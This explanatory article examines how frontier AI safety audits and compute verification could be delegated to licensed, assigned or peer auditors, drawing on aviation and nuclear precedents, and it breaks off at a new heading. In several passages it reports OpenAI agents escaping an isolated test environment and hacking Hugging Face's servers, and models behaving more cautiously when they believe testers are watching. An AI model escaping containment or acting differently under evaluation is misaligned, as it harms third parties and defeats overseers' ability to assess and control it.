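# Handing AI safety audits and compute verification to outside and peer auditors

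## Why developers would let outsiders check their safety work

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models that are at or near the most capable level. They do most of the safety checking on their own models and report their own use of computing power. In delegated oversight, another body does some of that checking for a company or government that would otherwise do it itself. This body may be a third-party auditor, which the developer neither owns nor runs, or an inspectorate that several companies fund together. Accounting, shipping and nuclear power have relied on such arrangements for decades. In AI they are recent, and until 2026 they were mostly short, voluntary tests before a model's release.

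### What developers check now

Before a release, a developer tests what the new model can do and how it tends to behave. Testers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure dangerous skills such as hacking. Others look for unrequested behaviour, such as lying or taking on tasks outside the assignment. A developer that finds strong hacking skill may add safeguards, such as making the model decline certain requests from the general public. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the safeguards. Developers set rules for much of this in a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This published document states which risks the company tests for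 and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The company's own staff judge whether it has followed the framework, unless an outsider has a right to check.

The public learns about this work mainly from system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, and these often give little detail on how the company reached its results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list what a reader of public material can rarely establish: the exact conditions of a test, whether the result holds under other conditions, and whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. They blame incentives as much as secrecy. A company that competes on speed and capability also decides when its own model is too risky to release, so its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Even on honest teams, colleagues who work closely together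 tend to keep their doubts to themselves.

Publishing everything would not solve this problem. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon, and a full description of a safeguard would help people break it. Other material is a trade secret or means little to non-specialists. The evidence therefore stays with insiders, who have a stake in the answer, and most impartial outsiders see too little of it to judge. An auditor could help by reading the confidential material and publishing a conclusion about it, though the public would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company.

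Developers have some reasons of their own to accept outside audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that an outsider may find a fault before it causes an expensive accident, and that a credible report can reassure business customers, insurers and courts. There is some evidence that audits improve safety. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. The commercial benefit is so far more of a prediction. Audits also cost money and take time, and a company may fall behind its rivals if it is the only one audited, which is why Brundage and colleagues want wide participation.

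### Evaluation, verification and audit

Suppose that a developer announces that its new model refuses 99 of every 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. (The example is invented, but claims of this type are common.)

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might write several hundred harmful requests, some plain and some disguised as homework or routine security work, and count how many the model refuses. The tester could also switch off the safeguards and see how well the model attacks a practice network, to learn how much safety depends on the refusals.

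Verification checks whether a specific claim by the developer is true. For a test result, the verifier uses test logs and version records to check that the company ran the test it describes, on the version it released, and counted every result. The verifier might never talk to the model. A reported refusal rate can be false even if the released model refuses almost everything, because the figure came from an earlier version. Even an accurate rate can be worth very little if the test requests were too easy.

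An audit is a structured examination that combines verification and evaluation against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. The developer's safety framework might, for example, forbid releasing a model with strong hacking skills unless its safeguards withstand determined misuse. The auditor would use that rule as the criterion, test the model with new requests, check the 99 per cent figure against the logs, interview the people who approved the release, and report whether the company had kept its rule. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" more broadly, for any activity that involves evaluation, verification or both, so a company that announces an assessment has not necessarily agreed to an audit.

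An audit is also only as good as its tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise from test results to other settings. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment relevant to the refusal example. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied who the model believed it was talking to. The differences were small on average, but the model tended to answer more cautiously when it believed it was talking to employees of AI labs. An auditor whom the model recognises as a tester may therefore record a better refusal rate than the public would get.

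### Who hands the checking to whom

In the simplest arrangement, a developer hires an auditor, agrees on the scope and grants access, so the auditor takes instructions from the company it is examining. Customers, investors, insurers, lawmakers and the public rely on the result, but most of them are not parties to the contract. Anthropic made an agreement of this kind in September 2026 with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff are to serve as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. NPR noted that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote the use of its AI tools.

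Companies can instead set up a peer auditing body, an organisation that companies in an industry create and fund to inspect its members. American nuclear utilities did so after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Members instruct the inspectors jointly, through the body's rules and board, which makes it harder for any one company to pick a lenient inspector. The other members are the first to rely on the findings, because a disaster at one company can bring new laws and public anger on all of them. The public may also benefit, even without reading the reports.

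A government that lacks the staff or expertise to inspect developers can also require private inspectors to do the work and set by law what they must examine. The government then relies on the results to decide whether a company has obeyed the law, and the public relies on them too, even if the company pays for the inspection. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the laws of three American states as the beginnings of such a system and compares the future inspectors to financial accounting firms.

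Real schemes can fall between these categories. In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies promised the government they would work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but the promise was voluntary and the companies would do the hiring themselves.

### Why check compute

Compute is the computing work done to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute verification means checking what a developer says about how much compute it used and for what. Brundage and colleagues give a training compute figure as an example of a claim a verifier could confirm.

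Such claims are attractive to check because computing on this scale is physical and expensive. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity, and somebody has to buy all of it. The total is also countable. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of full speed, they perform

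10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

An inspector can set a ceiling on the compute used in a run without access to the model, knowing only the type and number of the chips and the length of the run. The ceiling is the most those chips could have done at full speed, which is 8.64 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP here.

The amount of compute used does not show whether a model is safe, however. Two developers could use the same amount and end up with one model that refuses to attack a hospital's network and another that does it on request. Checking a promise that a model will behave well requires evaluations. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability rather than compute because capability relates more directly to risk. Compute verification is better suited to claims about scale and pace. An inspector can check a promise to train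 nothing above a certain size against chip counts and electricity bills. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI in September 2026, he wanted embedded evaluators to make the slowdown verifiable, and part of their job would be to find out what the companies' chips were doing.

### From pilots to demands

Outside checks of frontier models were at first much looser than audits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that develops tests of dangerous capabilities. Its team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, received early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and also worked with Anthropic's Claude. METR later said people should not regard it as having audited either model, and described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. The researchers had signed non-disclosure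 agreements and were neither entitled nor required to report their findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform release decisions. They could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and they never had the final version that the public got, which OpenAI had improved in ways relevant to the abilities they were testing.

The practice then widened. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and that for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests in areas that included deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. It describes these as a supplement to its own tests under the Preparedness Framework. By 2025, when it published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI also had voluntary agreements with the American and British government institutes. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third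 party evaluations*, which OpenAI posted in May 2026, called outside evaluation critical to the safety ecosystem.

Even so, the terms outside evaluators got remained limited. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine a model named Astra before its public release, but it got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

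Events in the summer of 2026 changed the argument over outside safety checks. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had also gone beyond the intended boundaries during cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners.

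The partners' incidents show that outside testing carries its own risks, but critics were mainly concerned about dependence on the developer's account. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the Hugging Face attack. METR then called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents.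 OpenAI responds that it has published technical and independent reports, and that every major lab has had the same problem.

OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, the day Bonta filed his suit, naming METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors. The company promised them some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and conversations with engineers, and linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The commercial case for outside checking had existed for years by then, so public and political pressure probably better explains the timing of this access.

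### What a scheme has to settle

The November agreements already raise the question of whether a company should choose its own auditors and, if not, who should. OpenAI selected the assessors and in many cases also approves individual team members, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Access is just as contested. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and an auditor with no way to contest a refusal cannot know the real reason for it.

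Somebody has to keep the auditor's working papers, which record the evidence examined, the tests done and the reasons for the conclusion, and somebody has to decide who may read them after an accident. A developer can also influence an auditor without paying it a fee. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Somebody also needs the power to delay a release or impose a penalty, because otherwise a developer can ignore a bad finding.

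Finally, auditors make mistakes, and someone has to be able to catch them. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged that the agents' judgment was significantly worse than that of human researchers.

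## Who appoints and licenses the auditor

Developers of frontier models have appointed most of their outside auditors themselves, as OpenAI did with its November assessors. A government can instead license auditors and let developers choose among them, or a public body can assign an auditor to each developer. The method of appointment affects how frank an auditor can be without risking dismissal, because whoever appoints an auditor can usually also dismiss it.

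### Free choice, licensed lists and assignment

A developer that can freely choose its auditor can start at once, without a new law or agency. It can look for people who understand its systems, which matters in a field with few qualified auditors. But the developer also negotiates the scope of the work and decides whether to renew the contract, so an auditor that hopes for renewal has a reason to soften findings even if nobody at the developer asks.

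Free choice also allows auditor shopping, in which a company moves to a more lenient auditor or lets the present one know that it might. Shopping can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose that three auditors differ in their judgment, and that each has a 70 per cent chance of objecting to a particular release. (The numbers are invented, and the auditors judge independently of one another.) If somebody assigns one of them at random, the release passes 30 per cent of the time. If the developer can sound out all three and hire one that would not object, the release fails only when all three object, so it passes with probability

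1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.66.

The chance of passing has more than doubled, although no auditor has lowered its standards. A real developer could not know every verdict in advance, but it could learn much from an auditor's earlier reports and from discussions of the audit's scope.

Licensing keeps the worst auditors out of the market. In the same example, suppose that only careful auditors get a licence and each has an 85 per cent chance of objecting. A developer that shops among three of them gets its release through 39 per cent of the time, down from 66 per cent. Random assignment from the same list would cut this to 15 per cent. Licensing therefore deals with incompetence and carelessness better than with shopping, because the developer can still look for the most lenient auditor on the list.

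Some rules let the company choose its auditor but make it harder to shop for a lenient one. Publicly traded American companies, for example, must tell the securities regulator within four business days when they change auditors, and must disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor. Investors can then ask whether the auditor left because of what it found.

Assignment by a public body gives the auditor the most protection from the developer, because the auditor no longer risks losing the client over a harsh report. It also requires the most of the government, because officials must know which auditors are competent to examine which systems. Officials could misuse the power by sending a hostile auditor to a company that has fallen out with the administration. A developer may have good reasons to refuse a particular auditor, such as weak computer security or a contract with a rival.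 A workable scheme would probably need to let the developer object on stated grounds and have someone else decide whether the objection is sound.

### Appointments under the companies' own promises

Governments have long assigned supervisors to work inside large banks alongside the employees. Amodei (2026) cited this precedent in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, when he proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators. These evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require other developers to do the same.

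The banking comparison is weak on appointment because a bank does not select its government supervisors, whereas Anthropic was free to select its evaluators. Amodei gave METR as an example of a suitable organisation, and Anthropic reached an agreement with Accenture later that month. Anthropic may have chosen well, but an evaluator it can replace is in a weaker position than a bank supervisor.

In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He lists embedded evaluators and "testing and auditing" as separate principles, so he evidently does not expect evaluators inside the company to replace a separate audit. The other three are risk assessments, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better AI systems without restraint), and a slower pace at the frontier.

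Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed much of this but asked who would audit the risk assessments and who would decide whether they were good enough. He noted that Anthropic had written one framework to satisfy SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, while keeping its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He took this as a sign that a company could give the authorities one document and run itself by another. If he is right, even an auditor with a secure appointment could check the wrong document, so whoever appoints the auditor also needs a say in the criteria.

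Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI entered a similar arrangement when they and Anthropic signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The six companies agreed to four layers of control: technical controls and monitoring, an internal team to check that these work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board to receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause on the outside auditor, under which each company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

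The clause does not define "auditor" or "independent". A company could therefore claim to have met the promise by hiring a large consulting firm that sells it other services, a small nonprofit that depends on it for access to models, or a specialist with no other connection to it. The words "as intended" add to the difficulty because the company decides what it intends its controls to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Trump called the promises morally binding, but Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

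Supporters can reply that voluntary audits can start before standards are agreed, and that early audits may help people write better standards. The signatories undertook to meet and establish standards and best practices, and they accepted in the text that it might later make sense to put these steps into law. Hiring an auditor now also gets outsiders into the companies during the years that legislation is likely to take. This is a fair argument for starting, but a weaker one for leaving the terms vague, because even a voluntary accord could have ruled out auditors with a financial interest in the client.

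On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and set dates. According to CNA (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce a process for implementing the internal controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

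Each company is to hire its auditor only four weeks after the meeting, a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due. An auditor could help shape the standards during that month, which might improve them, but it would then be checking its client against rules it had helped the client write. The short deadline also favours firms that already work with a developer, since a newcomer would have to negotiate access and security terms within weeks.

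### A government licence for verifiers

Amodei had proposed a stronger role for the government in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and called for mandatory testing of models above a compute threshold. A qualified third party would assess each model's risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He left open whether this third party should be a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, or a set of private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

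If an agency did the testing, a developer could not choose its tester. If authorised private bodies did it, which Amodei calls a "regulatory markets" approach, the developer might choose among several, and they would compete for its business. He also wants the government's power to block a dangerous model protected against political favouritism, and a power to assign auditors would need similar protection.

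The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to license private auditors of frontier AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning, and sets two separate auditing duties that depend on company size.

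The compliance audit applies to "large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each would have to hire a third party every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor would not need a licence, but it would need demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the fee depend on the result.

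A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, so it could find fault with a rule even if the developer had followed it. Both kinds of audit apply only to developers that meet a revenue test as well as a spending test, so a start-up that spent $20 billion on training but had almost no sales would need neither.

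To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan that covers its test methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications, and how it would prescribe corrections, check that developers make them, and keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise on issuing and revoking licences. These requirements for auditors are much fuller than the accord's, but the Under Secretary would still have to write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest.

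The verifier's central judgment, whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, would be difficult even with good rules. Under the bill, the level is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, given the likelihood and size of both. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. Two competent verifiers could agree on the danger and still disagree about the benefits. The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives lets a developer retain any licensed organisation, so a developer could look for a verifier with a more optimistic view.

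The bill's main counterweight is the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved failed to reach the acceptable level, unless the verifier could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to carry out. Other grounds for revocation include misleading plans, lost independence and obsolete methods. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, argues that this would create a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. It also prefers competing methods to a single test written into law, which could soon be out of date.

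If verifiers believed the government would revoke their licences for lenient work, they would have a strong reason to report weaknesses frankly. But catastrophes are rare, and a lenient verifier might collect fees for years before an accident exposed its work. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three organisations could examine the largest developers, because removing one would leave its clients with little choice and the remaining verifiers with a great deal of power.

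Licensing also works only if officials can recognise a sound method. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously difficult to construct, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. An office that approved verifiers' plans would have to judge scientific questions that researchers still dispute. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, compares the bill's one-sentence definition of the Under Secretary with the long list of duties assigned to that official, which include writing the licensing rules, revising the thresholds for coverage and receiving incident reports.

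A weak office could delay the whole scheme. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would have one year to retain a verifier, starting when the office first licensed one with capacity to take on the work. If the office licensed nobody, that duty would never begin. Even on a prompt schedule, the first licensed assessments could come well over a year after the law passed, so the voluntary appointments under the accord have some value in the meantime.

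The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so the official who licenses verifiers would depend on the administration in power. The bill covers independence from the AI industry in much more detail than independence from politics. An administration that wanted faster AI development could license lenient verifiers, and its successor could replace the official and tighten the rules.

### State laws and the European code

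The question of whether Congress should license auditors is linked to whether states may make their own rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the July bill would have stopped states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in several fields, including third-party audits. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective. A state that distrusted the developers' choice of auditor could then, in principle, assign one itself.

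*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports arguments for and against overriding state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wanted one consistent standard for companies that operate in all 50 states. A single national auditing licence would spare developers from hiring several auditors for the same model, but if the one licensing office were lax, there would be no other standard to fall back on.

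The bill's prospects are uncertain. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of his wider AI package could reach a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. That may help Trahan's revised version. Sam Liccardo, another California Democrat, told Saxena's audience in September that third-party auditing already had support from large developers and safety advocates.

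Much of the federal bill's licensing design resembles SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025. Under the original text, the state attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" based on their plans for reducing risk. Developers could volunteer to be certified by one of these organizations in exchange for some legal protection in injury lawsuits. That protection would give companies a reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the easiest certificate to get. Legislators later changed the bill substantially, so the original text is more useful as an example of licensing design than as a guide to California law.

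AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, took a lighter approach in its early text. AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and the public could report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Customers can use such a register to see who is in the business, and it helps the state trace complaints. But enrolment is much weaker evidence of competence than a licence would be, and clients remain free to choose their auditor.

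Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency laws that Anthropic helped pass, and he presents mandatory third-party testing as the step beyond them. Trahan's office told Saxena that the federal package would bring all three states' frontier safety laws under federal law.

The European Union has gone further than the American accord in describing a suitable evaluator. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that could cause harm on a very large scale, which European law calls systemic risk. The developers still choose the evaluators, who need expertise in the relevant risk, skill and experience in model evaluation, and suitable information security.

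The code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two main cases: if its model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible while auditors are scarce, but a company that offers poor terms may also find that nobody qualified applies. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign. The code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

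The table compares the schemes, with the two duties in the FRONTIER Act on separate lines.

| Scheme | Who must undergo an audit or evaluation | Who chooses the auditor | What qualifies the auditor | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Third-party status | No; the company's own commitment |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The six signatories | Each company | "Independent" and "external", without a definition | No |
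| Amodei's proposal, June 2026 | Developers of models above a compute threshold | Open: an agency does the testing, or authorised private bodies do | Government status or authorisation | Only if legislators adopt it |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (July text) | Large developers | The developer | Competence and no financial interest in the client | Only if Congress passes it |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (July text) | Very large developers | The developer, from licensed organisations | A federal licence | Only if Congress passes it |
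| California SB 813 (original 2025 text) | Developers that volunteer | The developer, from designated bodies | Designation by the attorney general | Certification is optional |
| California AB 1405 (early 2025 text) | No new duty on developers | The client | Enrolment with a state agency | Would bind auditors |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with exceptions | The developer | Risk expertise, evaluation skill and information security | Signing is voluntary; the AI Act binds |

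Only the agency version of Amodei's proposal would stop developers from choosing their own auditors. The other schemes let developers choose, and differ mainly in how much they require of the auditor.

### Aviation and the 737 MAX

The FAA, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, relies heavily on the companies it regulates. It has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, and federal law allows it to delegate examinations, tests and the issuing of certificates to qualified private persons. For decades it appointed individual engineers, many of whom worked for manufacturers. Under rules adopted in 2005, it can instead grant an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) to a company, which then runs a unit of its own employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf.

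An engineer in such a unit may judge whether a design meets federal standards while depending on the manufacturer for a pay rise. The arrangement survives because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone else, and because routine approvals would take far longer if government staff made them all. In principle, it also lets the FAA concentrate on designs that are new or especially dangerous.

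The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this division of labour can fail. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, and the FAA had delegated much of the work of approving it to Boeing's own unit.

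An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked. The agency had received information about the system in fragments, through separate groups, which made the effect of the changes hard to recognise. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. An agency that knows too little about a system cannot judge well which decisions about it are safe to hand over.

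The US House transportation committee was harsher in its final report of September 2020. It described conflicts of interest among Boeing's authorised representatives and cases in which they failed to pass important information to the FAA. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected movement of the kind MCAS could cause, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure.

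Another inquiry, by a special committee that Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao had appointed, concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating. The crashes show that a manufacturer's staff can withhold information the regulator needs, and that a regulator who knows little about a system may not notice. But they are not evidence that delegation always fails, because safety in American commercial aviation had improved for decades while the FAA was delegating.

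Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new member of a design company's ODA unit. Companies previously selected these members on their own authority. The law also bars managers from interfering with unit members' work for the FAA, and violators can be fined. It restricts delegation for critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how people will respond to them, because such assumptions were a central mistake with MCAS.

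The new rules did not remove the pressure. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the opportunities for interference, but warned that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing. The agency alleged, among other things, that an employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule, even though the member had found that the plane did not meet the standards.

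The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. It had earlier taken back the final safety certification of individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from Boeing. In late September 2025 it began to return part of this work, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA regularly compare its own inspections with the company's.

An outside organisation employs embedded AI evaluators and sets their salaries, which gives them one clear advantage over Boeing's unit members. But aviation is now stricter about appointments. The FAA must approve each new person who will judge a manufacturer's designs on the agency's behalf, while OpenAI often approves the people who will judge its models.

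## Industry bodies in which companies inspect one another

Companies that set up a peer auditing body can lend it inspectors from their own staff, who know the technology well. The best-known body of this type is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear utilities founded in December 1979.

In March of that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Much the same thing had happened in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States now belongs to INPO.

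### How a nuclear inspection works

INPO inspects each plant about every two years, sending a team of roughly 20 people for two weeks. The team includes permanent INPO employees, staff on loan from a utility for a year or two, and peers from other plants who join for a single inspection. A shift manager from Georgia might watch a control-room crew in Illinois and notice shortcuts that someone from outside the industry would miss.

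The team studies the plant's performance data before visiting. On site, the inspectors watch operators and maintenance crews at work, interview staff, and compare what they see with INPO's performance objectives, which go beyond the legal minimum. They discuss their observations with staff as they go, so that staff can correct factual mistakes. They also look for common causes behind separate problems. Several badly labelled valves, for example, may point to a supervisor who never checks finished work.

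INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and presents the findings to the utility's chief executive, who must respond with an improvement plan. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but the other chief executives learn the grade. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO's first decade, describes a closed annual meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives how each company had scored, so the head of a badly run plant had his score revealed to the people whose opinion mattered most to him.

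The grade also affects what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants, is a mutual insurer, so the utilities own it and share one another's losses. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A utility that left INPO would therefore have trouble insuring its reactors.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, has kept all its powers. It licenses reactors, stations its own inspectors at every plant, and can impose fines or order a shutdown. However, it relies on INPO in some areas. For example, it generally accepts INPO's accreditation of a plant's staff training programme as evidence that the programme meets federal rules.

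### Why the utilities listened

Rees took his title from the utilities' belief that a serious accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. The Price-Anderson Act also gives each utility a direct financial reason to care how the others run their plants. If an accident causes more damage than the responsible utility's liability insurance covers, every other reactor operator must contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor.

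Even so, peer pressure could fail for years. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the company's board a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two most senior executives left in early 1988. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends on the NRC, because a utility that ignores its peers knows that the regulator can close its plant.

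American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum possible output around 1980 and about 90 per cent in the 2000s, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) links a 10 per cent rise in operating performance to the sale of reactors to companies that ran several of them in competitive markets. INPO and the NRC also both failed to catch dangerous damage in time at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

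The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, extended peer review to other countries, but its members answered to many different regulators, some of them weak, and had no common insurer that could raise their premiums after a poor review. Its reviews also concentrated on how staff operated a plant and did not question much of its design.

That gap mattered at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Its owner, TEPCO, was a WANO member but had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the one that hit was about 14 metres high. Afterwards, WANO added emergency planning, severe accidents and aspects of plant design to its reviews, and decided to hold them more often. The Japanese utilities replaced their own peer body with one modelled more closely on INPO. Peers are good at noticing departures from normal practice but can easily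 overlook a danger that the whole industry has underestimated.

### Responsible Care

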